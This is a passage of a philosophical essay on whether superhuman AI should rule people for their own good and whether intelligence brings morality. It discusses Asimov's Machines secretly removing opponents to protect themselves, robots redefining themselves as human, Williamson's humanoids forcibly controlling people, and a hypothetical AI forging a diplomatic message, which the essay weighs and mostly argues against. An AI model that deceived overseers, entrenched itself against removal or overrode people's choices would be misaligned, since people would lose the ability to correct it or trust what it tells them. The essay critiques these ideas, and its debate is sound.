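A superhuman mind might keep quiet out of respect rather than indifference. Challis tells the narrator that humanity's work is to add to its knowledge little by little, and that people would gain nothing from a revelation they had not earned. A mind that agreed with him might let people work things out for themselves, as a father may let his daughter finish a jigsaw puzzle although he can see where every piece goes.

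A father who leaves his daughter alone out of respect for her independence can look much like one who is ignoring her. The difference shows when she asks for help or reaches for the fire. Similarly, a superhuman mind that respected people's independence would have to pay attention to them, so that it knew what they were trying to do for themselves and could tell when they were in serious trouble. It would answer if they asked for help, and it would accept a refusal. An indifferent mind would do none of this, though both minds might stay silent for a hundred years.

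Respect for independence is a poor reason for a superhuman mind to withhold a cure that people are begging for, since anyone who does not want it can refuse it. Challis, who has money, leisure and a library, may prefer mystery for himself, but he has no authority to choose it for a labourer whose son is dying. The son does not benefit if researchers one day enjoy solving the problem unaided.

A mind that helps too readily could still do harm. Doctors might stop looking for cures if they could ask the mind for them, and they would then be helpless if it lost interest. After Golem falls silent, its closest human companions feel orphaned, though they had relied on it only for conversation. A mind that might leave should prefer help that people can keep using without it. A drug formula that human chemists can follow would qualify, because factories could keep making the drug after the mind had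 gone.

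## Ruling people for their own good

A superhuman mind could send a hospital the formula for a drug, but it could not end famine or war just by sending information. Those result from what people do, so a mind that felt obliged to prevent them might conclude that it had to govern. Plato wanted his philosophers to return to the cave to rule, not just to give advice. Several novelists have imagined minds that take charge because they want people to be well. These minds differ in how much they interfere and how much they admit to.

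### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's robots follow Three Laws, in order of priority. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, and it must protect itself. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four robot brains called the Machines plan the world's economy. They only give advice, but nearly everyone follows it, and wars have ended.

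Then small things go wrong. A steel company produces too much, a canal in Mexico runs two months late, and the mercury mines at Almadén fall behind. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, finds that several of the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit it, and he plans to ban the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that the Machines are causing the errors themselves. They know how far each manager tends to disobey, allow for it, and arrange matters so that their opponents lose their jobs. She reconstructs their reasoning roughly as follows:

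1. No Machine may harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm.
2. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else.
3. Destroying the Machines would cause the worst disruption of all.
4. So the Machines must protect themselves, for humanity's sake, by moving their opponents out of the way.
5. People would be unhappy if they learned that the Machines were steering them, and unhappiness is a harm.
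6. So the Machines must keep it secret.

The third premise is true largely because the economy has come to depend on the Machines. Any ruler who makes himself indispensable can truthfully say that removing him would be a disaster. The fifth premise includes the pain of finding out but leaves out the loss of any chance to object. Secrecy also prevents people from checking the second premise. Calvin admits that only the Machines know what is ultimately good for humanity. That good might be a life of farming or a rigid caste system, and she thinks the Machines would take people there "preferably without telling us", although those headed for the lowest caste might want to know.

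The Machines are at least gentle. A man who loses his factory gets another job, whereas Byerley's open plan would have barred every member of the Society from responsible work. Judged by results alone, the Machines' method is better. But the Society could have fought a ban in court or at an election, and nobody can appeal against a production error that he believes was his own fault.

Calvin also argues that humanity never controlled its future, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, economic forces and the fortunes of war. The comparison fails because the Machines, unlike storms, have a plan for humanity. People can study storms and build stronger roofs, but the Machines would already have accounted for any attempt to resist them.

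*Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012) recounts that the Machines later phase themselves out because they judge self-determination to be the greatest human good. If they are right, their secret rule had deprived people of what mattered most. They also decide to phase themselves out without asking anyone.

### The Zeroth Law

Asimov turned the Machines' first premise into a formal law in his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* describes this Zeroth Law, under which a robot must not injure humanity as a whole or allow it to come to harm through inaction. The First Law, which protects individuals, applies only where it does not conflict with the Zeroth. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* traces the idea to the dying words of the detective Elijah Baley, who tells his robot friend Daneel that no single death matters, because each person's work becomes part of a tapestry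 of human lives.

The clause about inaction makes the Zeroth Law very demanding. Under the First Law, it obliges a robot to pull a drowning man out of a river, but when applied to humanity, it obliges a robot to take over the government if it would govern better than people do. A robot can usually tell whether it is hurting someone, but it has to guess whether humanity will be better off in a thousand years, so in practice the law permits whatever the robot's forecast supports. Baley was talking about his own death, which he was entitled to regard as unimportant. A robot that thinks this way about other people's deaths is deciding for them that their lives can be sacrificed, and the comparison to threads in a tapestry leaves out what those people would suffer.

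The novel puts the law to a severe test. According to the reference publisher EBSCO's plot summary, Daneel and another robot, Giskard, track down conspirators who want to attack Earth. One of the conspirators sets off a device that will make Earth's uranium more radioactive. Giskard lets it run because he expects that a slowly dying Earth will drive its people to settle the galaxy. Then his brain fails under the strain of not knowing whether he was right. That uncertainty was a good reason to let the people of Earth decide. They might have chosen to emigrate if he had made the case to them, and those who preferred to stay would still have had a habitable planet.

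### Who counts as human

A ruler that must serve human beings can also change whom it counts as human. In Isaac Asimov's ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a company that rents out robots wants people on Earth to accept them. A robot that had to obey every human would take orders from toddlers and burglars, so the company's director of research, Harriman, designs two robots, George Nine and George Ten, to judge whose orders deserve obedience. They decide to obey whoever is most fit "by mind, character, and knowledge", regardless of appearance. George Ten, who dares not judge the question himself, then asks George Nine which reasoning being he has found superior to the rest. George Nine names him, and he names George Nine in return. They conclude that they are human beings within the meaning of the Three Laws and that they take priority over humans made of flesh.

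George Ten knows the danger of judging his own case. Earlier, he asks Harriman for a second opinion on his ideas because, when he has a thought, "the mere fact that I have created it commends it to me". This is admirable, but the reviewer he requests is nearly a copy of himself and stands to gain from the same conclusion.

The Georges also use the same ranking by fitness to decide whom to obey and whom to protect. Fitness is a sensible guide to whose instructions to follow, which is why patients take a doctor's advice about medicine, but not to whom to protect. A lifeguard does not swim to the cleverest person first. Yet when George Ten asks how he will obey the First Law, George Nine answers that if someone has to be harmed, the fittest should be harmed least. The robots never break their laws, but they come to believe that they are the human beings the laws refer to.

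They keep this to themselves. On George Ten's advice, the company builds small robot birds that eat fruit flies and plans other robot animals to help manage the environment. Harriman hopes these will make people less afraid of robots, so that humanoid servants can return one day. In storage, the Georges whisper to each other over a month about a future society that will chiefly protect beings like themselves.

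### Williamson's humanoids

The humanoid robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947; reprinted in Moskowitz's *Doorway Into Time*) interfere in everything and politely explain why, whereas Asimov's Machines interfere a little and hide it. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes the humanoids' Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", as a shorter statement of Asimov's basic rules.

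Underhill sells clumsy androids in a small town. The humanoids offer every household a free trial, then ask it to sign over its property in return for total service. When he says he would rather run his own business, one tells him, "You have no choice, really." They put him out of business, rebuild his house with doors that only they can open, forbid suicide, and remove whatever might hurt his family. His son loses his football and skates, and his wife, Aurora, loses her kitchen knives, needles and sweets. The humanoids then take her novels, because the books are about unhappy people.

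Aurora's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His research had helped to destroy his home planet in a war, and he wanted machines that could save people from themselves. Years later an intruder tried to kill him, and the humanoids operated on the man's brain. Afterwards the man lay in bed grinning and whispering that he liked them. Sledge then toured the planet and found "utter futility", because people had nothing left to do. He tried to change the Prime Directive but failed, because he had designed it to resist human meddling.

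If well-being were only feeling happy, the operation would have been a success, and the humanoids would have no reason to operate only on rebels. The intruder's contentment is poor evidence for this view, since the surgery would have left him content whatever it had taken from him. At the end they operate on Sledge too and, according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, say a brain tumour caused his rebellion. Underhill hastily assures them that he is perfectly happy. He sits with his hands folded, which Galaxy Press notes is a traditional sign of submission.

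Underhill's daughter Gay gives up the violin, though nobody forbids it, because she can never be as good as the humanoids who teach her. Being outclassed is a different harm from being controlled, and probably a lesser one, since people still play chess although computers beat every champion. Gay might have recovered if she had been able to find a human teacher, or had been free to take up something else, but the humanoids' bans leave people without such alternatives.

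### The argument from superior knowledge

The humanoids are a caricature of paternalism, and a wiser mind would let people have doorknobs. The general case for letting such a mind decide things for people might run like this:

1. The mind knows better than a person does what will make that person's life go well.
2. It wants the person's life to go well.
3. So the person would have a better life if the mind made the important decisions.
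4. So the mind may make them, even against the person's will.

The first step treats two kinds of knowledge as one. A mind might know far better than a climber whether a rope will hold, but whether it also knows better if a dangerous climb is worth the risk depends on whether greater intelligence brings better moral judgment. The last step needs further support, because being better at a decision does not give anyone the right to make it. A grandmaster who sees a beginner about to lose his queen may not reach over and move the piece. The mind could also tell the climber about the rope, and it would have reason to overrule her only if she ignored good advice.

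John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may force a competent adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never just for her own good. But he allowed others to step in when someone is unaware of a danger. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he should normally be left to decide whether to cross.

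Mill opposed interfering with people for their own good partly because they know their own circumstances and feelings better than officials do, so interference will often go wrong. A superhuman mind would weaken this objection but might not remove it. In "The Evitable Conflict", an official admits that the Machines cannot replace cotton buyers, who judge a tuft's grade by feel, and perhaps by taste, without being able to explain how. People may know in the same way which job or spouse suits them. A superhuman mind could perhaps learn this too, but only by watching people more closely than most of them would like.

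Mill's other reasons still apply even if the mind never makes a mistake. He thought that people develop judgment and character by choosing, as they develop muscles by using them. He imagined machines, "automatons in human form", that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange men and women for them. He also said a person's own way of arranging his life is best, not because it is best in itself, but "because it is his own mode". Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he imagined a perfect despot, a man of "superhuman mental activity" who manages all the affairs of "a mentally passive people", and asked what sort of human beings such a system could produce. Underhill, who ends Williamson's story with his hands folded because the machines have left him nothing to do, is an example of what it might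 produce.

A paternalist could reply that character is one more part of a good life, so a clever enough mind would leave people just as much choice as they needed to develop it. Parents do this when they let a child choose between two coats. But Mill's point about a person's own way of living is harder to answer this way, because a woman whose choices a mind has quietly selected for their educational value is not really running her own life.

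### The people Mill left out

Mill excluded children from his principle, an exception few people would dispute. He also excluded what he called backward societies, whose people he compared to children. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" as long as it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Mill worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

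A superhuman mind could use this exclusion against humanity as a whole by claiming that all of us, including Mill, are still children and that it is the adult. Mill would not have to agree. He says that liberty applies once people have become "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". Ordinary people would still meet that standard after a superhuman mind arrived, because they could still learn from argument, perhaps more than before.

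The people of India could learn from argument too, and Mill's view of them should make everyone suspicious of rulers who decide that other people are children, since the rulers usually benefit from the decision. Mill's conditions at least give a way to test such rulers, because a despotism that really aimed to improve people would work to end its own rule. The Machines, which finally retire, pass this test better than the humanoids, who tell Sledge that they will serve men forever.

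### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society, the Culture, in which superhuman minds look after people without treating them as children. In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), Banks explains that it has about thirty trillion people and no money, and that machines do all the necessary work. Artificial intelligences called Minds run its starships and many of its artificial worlds. Anyone can call a vote on any question, and every human or machine the result would affect has one vote.

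The reference article *The Culture* says that the Culture avoids force except to protect others, which makes it close to Mill's ideal. A murderer gets a slap-drone, a robot that follows him for life to stop him from killing again. Banks says that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, but Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) points out that the criminal has no choice about the drone. Still, the drone is there to protect other people, whereas a humanoid would also take away his skates to keep him from hurting himself.

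People can leave the Culture, but they lose its technology, and Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, watches them to make sure they don't gain too great an advantage over the inhabitants of their new home. When the Culture was deciding whether to fight the alien Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately. The minority who opposed the war declared themselves neutral, and many never rejoined. They could leave even over whether to go to war, which suggests that the right to leave is real.

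The people who stay depend on the Minds' courtesy. Banks says that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to them. *The Culture* notes that characters in several of the novels wonder whether the Minds secretly steer the votes. A critic quoted in Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* says that the Minds play out the main plot of *Excession* over the humans' heads. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, observes that citizens can tell the Minds to stop listening to their conversations, and that the Minds appear to obey. Citizens have no way to be certain that they do.

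Banks also takes Williamson's worry seriously. He writes that people hate feeling useless as well as feeling exploited, and that the Culture's humans would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty. They feel useful partly through the good that Contact does elsewhere. This is a fairly weak purpose, since few of them are involved in that work, but nobody stops them from finding a better one.

### Moralities for the few

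The Machines have a reason for hiding what they do, and a respectable tradition in philosophy supports their secrecy. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an act that would be wrong if done openly might be right if done in secret. A doctor's lie, for instance, might comfort a dying woman, but if everyone knew that doctors told such lies, no patient would believe good news. Sidgwick concluded that an "enlightened few" might rightly follow refined rules that would be dangerous to teach everyone else. He thought this doctrine would itself do harm if it spread, so it too should be kept fairly secret.

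R. M. Hare developed a less secretive version in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an archangel, with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who can work out the best action in each case by giving equal weight to the preferences of everyone it affects. The prole, at the other extreme, cannot do this at all and needs simple rules such as "keep your promises". The archangel doesn't need such rules himself, but he can work out which ones it would be best for proles to accept. Hare thought that real people are a mixture of both, and that we should mostly stick to good rules because we are biased and short of time. He reserved archangelic thinking for quiet moments and for cases where the rules conflict.

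Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In his view, it suited an elite that governed natives by principles it hid from them. The complaint is that the elite might be wrong, and also that the people it governs cannot criticise hidden principles and wrongly believe that they share a morality with their rulers.

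Hare could answer that he had no governing class in mind, since each of us is part archangel and part prole. That answer would fail if a superhuman mind existed, because that mind would be the archangel and everyone else would be proles. The division Hare placed inside each person would become a division between ruler and ruled. This arrangement would not have to be secret, however. A pharmacist gives customers a simple rule, to finish the whole course of tablets, and will explain the reasons to anyone who asks. An archangel could do the same with moral rules, as long as the rules worked just as well when people knew the reasons for them.

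### A forged message

One country is filling a dam, and the country downstream is about to send it an ultimatum. A superhuman mind that carries messages for both governments predicts that the ultimatum will start a war within ten days, and that the war will kill 200,000 people. The mind could change a few sentences so that the ultimatum reads as an invitation to talks. It is confident that the talks would succeed and that nobody would discover the change.

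For Sidgwick, whether the mind should forge the message depends on the chance of discovery. If the forgery came out, governments everywhere would stop trusting their messages, and the resulting conflicts might kill a million people. Counting only deaths, the mind should forge the message if the chance of discovery is below 20%, because a 20% chance of a million deaths equals the 200,000 lives the forgery would save. At 1%, the expected death toll from discovery is 10,000, and the case for forgery looks overwhelming. But the mind should also assure everyone that it would never alter a message. Anyone who suspected that it agreed with Sidgwick would have to ignore that assurance, so its policy would work only if people misunderstood what kind of mind they were dealing with.

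Hare's archangel would imagine itself in the place of each soldier, each farmer who needs the water, and each minister whose words it was changing. It would very probably forge the message, but a prole in a telegraph office should never do so, because clerks who think they are preventing wars are usually mistaken. It is hard to know whether the mind is more like the archangel or the prole. It might forecast troop movements very accurately and still overrate its own importance, and Hare would then advise it to keep to the rule.

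Mill's principle does not forbid the intervention, because a war harms people other than the ministers who start it, so stopping them is not paternalism. Mill would be more concerned about the method. He allows someone to seize the man at the bridge only if there is no time to warn him, and ten days is enough time to warn the ministers. The mind could tell both governments what it expects, show each what the other fears, and offer to host talks. Ministers who avoid a war this way learn something about avoiding the next one, which they would not learn if they were tricked into peace.

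A policy passes a test of public justification if the ruler could state it openly, with its reasons, and have the people under it accept it. Immanuel Kant similarly held in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if they depend on a principle that has to stay secret. A ruler can pass the test without announcing every act in advance. The philosopher Sissela Bok gives the example of unmarked police cars, which deceive individual drivers under a policy that the public can know about and debate. By this standard, the two countries might agree to let the mind hold back any threat of war for three days, provided it reports each delay within a year. They could not agree to let it rewrite their messages whenever it saw fit, because no message would then be worth sending.

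Following the test would mean allowing the war if a warning and a delay had both failed and only forgery could prevent it. It is hard to tell 200,000 families that openness mattered more, and many people would forgive the lie, but they could do so only if they heard about it. A mind would still be answerable to people if it forged one message in an emergency, confessed as soon as the danger was over and let them decide whether to go on using it. A standing policy of secret forgery would remove that accountability, and nobody could check the mind's record, because a war that never happens leaves no proof that it was going to.

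### Guardianship and domination

A guardian holds power over someone for that person's benefit and within enforceable limits. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes domination as the power to interfere in people's lives at will. On his account, a slave with a kind master is still dominated, even if the master never gives an order, because the kindness could stop tomorrow. Good intentions alone therefore don't make a superhuman ruler a guardian. Four features of its rule matter more, and these vary widely among the fictional rulers.

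| Rulers | Consent | Exit | Openness | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Machines | To advice, but not to hidden steering | None | No | Only when the Machines choose |
| The Georges | None | None | No | They intend to prevent it |
| The humanoids | Signatures, with no right to refuse | None | Mostly | None, even for their inventor |
| The Culture's Minds | Votes on shared questions | Yes, at a price | Uncertain | Whole habitats can secede |

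Consent counts only if people can refuse and the ruler has not manufactured their agreement. The humanoids ask Underhill for his signature but ruin him when he withholds it, and surgery produces the intruder's approval. One person's consent also does not bind another. Aurora accepts the free trial, and the humanoids refuse to leave when her husband tells them to.

For people who never agreed, or who have changed their minds, being able to leave matters more than consent, but they need somewhere to go. Sledge spends about fifty years moving from planet to planet, and the humanoids follow him to each one. To let people leave, a mind that governed the whole Earth would have to keep some places outside its control and accept that people there would smoke, fight fires badly and die of diseases it could have cured, though it might still offer them the cures.

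Openness lets people notice when they have a reason to object, but it helps them little if they can't act on that reason. The humanoids answer nearly every question Underhill asks, but knowing why he has no doorknobs doesn't make him any freer.

Reversibility means that people can take the power back in practice as well as in law. If a mind had run every hospital for sixty years, a vote to dismiss it would be useless unless some people still knew how to treat patients. A ruler that wanted its power to be reversible would keep training human doctors, engineers and judges, even though it did their jobs better. It would also avoid changes that no later vote could undo, such as brain surgery or slowly poisoning a planet.

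Parents have power over small children who did not consent and cannot leave. This is still guardianship, because childhood ends, parents are supposed to prepare the child for that, and courts can intervene if parents abuse their position. A superhuman mind could claim similar authority over a man while he was unconscious or confused, but not over healthy adults merely because they reasoned less well than it did.

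Pettit's definition raises a problem that even the Culture does not solve. A sufficiently powerful mind could cancel any right it had granted, so people's freedom to leave or dismiss it would last only as long as it wanted. Dividing the power among many minds would help if they disagreed often enough for some of them to defend people against the others. The Culture has huge numbers of Minds, and they split over the Idiran War. But they could also agree to keep a secret from ordinary people, who would have no sure way to tell whether they had.

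## Does greater intelligence bring better morality?

If a powerful enough mind could cancel any right it had granted, people living under it would depend on what it wanted. Optimists think it would want to treat them well, because a mind that understood everything else better than people do would presumably understand right and wrong better too.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines a careful version of this argument, which he takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. With its steps separated, it runs as follows:

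1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and it is possible to discover them.
2. A superhuman mind would discover them, because it would be better than people at discovering truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
4. So a superhuman mind would have some motivation to do what it ought to do.

Philosophers call the belief in such truths moral realism. Internalism is the view that moral judgment and motivation are linked, and externalists deny that link. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. But the argument depends on both views. If they were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably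 lower, and could be as low as 7%.

Optimists also need more than the conclusion that greater intelligence brings moral knowledge, because a mind can know what it ought to do and still not do it. A man who knows he ought to visit his mother may feel a twinge of guilt and stay at home. And what a superhuman mind ought to do might not be what people hope for.

### Whether better reasoning finds moral truth

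Moral truths might resemble mathematical ones. Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly will reach the same result. If moral truths are equally independent of who is looking for them, very different minds have a decent chance of agreeing about them. Sekatskaya claims no more than that, because how anyone discovers moral truths is an open question. Nobody can check whether a doctor may lie to a dying woman in the way that a trained person can check a proof line by line.

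A superhuman mind would at least avoid some common human mistakes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia but may really disagree about its consequences, which better forecasts could settle. Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) adds that people's moral verdicts change with the wording of a question, and that people cling to moral theories despite strong evidence against them. A superhuman mind could record all its judgments and check them for inconsistencies. But consistency can make a bad theory more dangerous, as in the case of Raskolnikov, who would have killed more people if he had applied his theory without hesitation.

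People sometimes cite history as evidence that understanding improves morals. In a short summary of his paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were far more committed Nazis than Heisenberg. Many of the scientists who did not support the Nazis had Jewish relatives or colleagues, which gave them reasons to object that had nothing to do with intelligence. All of these scientists were also human, so even a strong pattern among them would be weak evidence about a mind that lacked human feelings.

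The abolition of slavery and the spread of civil rights came as people grew more educated, but education may not fully explain them. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that much of this progress happened because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements, which chickens in factory farms cannot do. If so, people's morals improved partly because those they had wronged put pressure on them, and a superhuman mind would feel much less of that pressure.

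Evolution gives another reason for doubt, because natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and raise children, whether or not those beliefs were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that this makes it harder even to state the problem of giving AI the right values. Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, describes human moral thinking as a compressed copy of a larger space of moral distinctions, distorted by the need to survive. Waldner suggests that moral realists look for moral features that stay the same across many perspectives.

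A character in the short story *Moral Reality Check* wonders whether human writing is best understood as a corruption of some purer form of reason, which a machine trained on that writing might recover. This could work if people's errors were independent, because they would tend to cancel out. But if everyone in a village sets their clocks by the same slow church bell, comparing the clocks will not reveal the right time. All human cultures share an evolutionary history, so a bias that helped everyone's ancestors survive would look like a stable moral truth.

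### Kant's law and Firth's observer

Immanuel Kant's ethics offers an argument for expecting greater intelligence to bring better morality. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. One test of an action is whether the agent could will that everyone act on the same principle. Borrowing money with a promise to repay it that you know you can't keep fails the test, because if everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises. A superhuman mind could apply the test as well as any human. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) turns the test into a formal logic for machines, which evaluates an action together with its purpose and relies less on human-supplied moral intuitions. But a machine that correctly identifies a promise as false still needs a reason not to make it.

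Kant did not think that cleverness makes anyone good. In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he allows that the most rational being in the world might use its reason only to satisfy its inclinations, without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. In *Perpetual Peace* he says that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent. In his view, a being is moral because its reason can move its will directly, which is different from skill at getting what it wants.

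In Kant's view, a fully rational being is fully moral. The philosopher David Chalmers reasons that if this is true, and if rationality grows with intelligence, then machines that kept designing more intelligent machines would bring about a "morality explosion" along with an intelligence explosion, and the resulting minds would presumably be kind. Chalmers notes that rationality may not grow with intelligence, and that Kant may have built morality into his idea of rationality. He leans towards David Hume's opposing view, that a fully rational mind can have any values, but he isn't certain. He also sees a drawback in Kant's view for people who want to choose a machine's values, because a sufficiently intelligent successor might reject those values as irrational.

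In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine what everyone involved goes through. He has no personal stake, feels no passion for or against particular people, and is always consistent. He doesn't need to exist, just as a judge can ask what a reasonable person would have done without having an actual person in mind.

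A superhuman mind would come closer than any human to Firth's observer in knowledge, and perhaps in imagination, but not necessarily in impartiality. When John hung above the policeman Smithson, he knew about Smithson's sick wife and probably guessed what the news would do to her, but he cared more about his own mission. Firth also requires the observer to be normal in other respects. Without that condition, the observer could know and imagine everything, favour nobody, and feel nothing. It could even approve of suffering because it found suffering beautiful, as John comes close to doing. But the condition makes the observer an improved human being, so the theory gives little assurance about a mind whose reactions were never human.

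### Knowing without caring

Hume held that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions." A man can use reason to discover that the glass in front of him holds petrol and not gin, but he will put it down only because he does not want to drink petrol. Hume thought it would not be contrary to reason for someone to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Such a person would be monstrous, but he need not have made a mistake of fact or logic.

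Philosophers test the link between moral knowledge and motivation with the amoralist, who knows what is right and doesn't care. A professor might give a lucid lecture on why theft is wrong, then steal a student's purse that afternoon without hesitation or guilt. Externalists take her at her word and conclude that someone can know she ought not to steal and be unmoved. Internalists reply that she doesn't sincerely judge theft to be wrong and is only describing moral rules she doesn't accept.

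Dung accepts this reply for the sake of argument and shows that it does not help the optimist. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, so it does not imply that a mind which says "killing is wrong" will spare anyone. If the mind goes on to kill, internalists conclude only that it never made a sincere moral judgment.

The argument from intelligence to morality therefore uses "discovering moral truths" in two senses. The first is being able to answer moral questions correctly, which a superhuman mind may well do, but so can the professor. The second is making moral judgments that motivate the one who makes them, and nobody has shown that greater intelligence leads to this.

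The optimist could answer that understanding some things means being moved by them. Perhaps nobody could fully grasp what a burn feels like to a child, rather than just which nerves are firing, and remain indifferent. The essay *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves in this way, many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. But torturers seem to understand pain quite well, and they use that understanding. A mind might also lack this kind of insight and still predict every sound the child would make. Even if we denied that such a mind had superhuman understanding, it would be just as dangerous.

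Even if moral knowledge always motivated action, a mind might choose not to acquire it. Forethought observes that people may prefer not to learn facts that would move them to act against their own interests, and suggests that this is why they dislike lectures about giving to charity. Similarly, someone who enjoys bacon may decline to watch a film about pig farming. A superhuman mind could predict much better than people can which inquiries would change its aims, and avoid them.

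### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known denial that intelligence brings good aims is the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A highly intelligent mind could therefore have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

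Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple mind might have too little memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Greco and Reynolds in "Understand" illustrate the thesis in a milder form, since they have similar powers but different aims.

Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, a mind might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing we could call beliefs or desires.

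Bostrom also separates intelligence from any richer notion of rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild headache next Wednesday. He might book an operation without anaesthetic for a Tuesday and plan every detail perfectly. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom does not dispute that, but says the man could still be very intelligent. By the same reasoning, even if there were moral facts that every fully rational being would obey, a mind that fell short of full rationality could still outwit everyone.

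According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind can be both highly intelligent and immoral, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely this is. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be deeply connected with learning to respond to its other features. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a mind that became superhumanly intelligent would usually acquire moral abilities in the process, and removing them might damage the rest of its thinking.

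Dung replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation, so a mind could be the best ethicist in the world and still want only to make paperclips. The two may not be fully separate, because responding to someone's pain can include being moved by it as well as noticing it. But Railton's evidence comes from humans, whose moral and other abilities develop together in childhood. An artificial mind might acquire these abilities in a different order or by a different method.

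Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a more intelligent mind should be able to as well. Dung agrees that it could, but thinks it would have no reason to change its goal. A mind that wants only paperclips will see that it would make fewer if it stopped wanting them.

People do change what they live for, though, as when an ambitious lawyer has a daughter and stops caring about promotion. Dung answers that humans' true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This is doubtful, since some hunger strikers starve to death for a cause. His better answer is that humans and machines may differ, and that current methods often train a system to maximise a reward its designers chose, however pointless the reward. Even so, no one has proved that a superhuman mind would have one fixed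 goal and judge everything else by it.

### Truths that people would not welcome

People might still suffer even if a superhuman mind found the moral truth and acted on it. If total utilitarianism is true, for example, the mind might have a duty to give nearly all resources to happier beings. If post-persons have a higher moral status than people, it might be right to sacrifice people for them. Dung remarks that a morally adequate mind might cause humanity's extinction if extinction were good, and that we probably ought not to resist in that case.

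*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) warns that trying to make a mind friendly could leave people worse off than not trying. It argues that a mind can help people reliably only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have hopes, pains and friendships. Such a mind would be a rational agent in the full sense, so if Kant is right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. It might then discover some cosmic purpose, or a God to whom humans are irrelevant, and reluctantly set people aside. But understanding others from the inside does not have to change anyone's values, just as a novelist can understand a murderer without coming to share his aims.

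Forethought also expects the correct moral view, if there is one, to seem weird or alien to most people. Its essay is mainly about what people will do with the future, including people with superintelligent advisers. It compares such advice to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest, who would have had trouble seeing why it mattered. A superhuman mind might have no such trouble with an alien moral truth, so people could end up living beside a mind that acts for reasons they cannot follow.

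Lu goes further and says that if a machine's ethics became alien or incomprehensible to humans, this would be a significant sign that it had surpassed them. It could equally be a sign that something had gone wrong. People cannot follow the thoughts of a great mathematician or a delirious patient, and they cannot use their own confusion to tell the two apart. Lu also expects a superhuman mind to act on its moral principles without weakness of will, because every decision could come from a single plan. That would be excellent if the principles were good, but if they were bad, the machine would lack the hesitation that sometimes stops people from acting on their theories.

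If moral realism is false, there are no mind-independent moral truths for every mind to discover. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles, small differences in direction will leave them far apart. On this view, a mind that started with different values from ours and reflected for much longer would probably end up with a morality unlike any human one.

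The absence of moral truths would also have an advantage. A mind that cared about people could never discover an alien moral truth that made caring wrong, though it might lose its concern in some other way.

### Inherited sympathy

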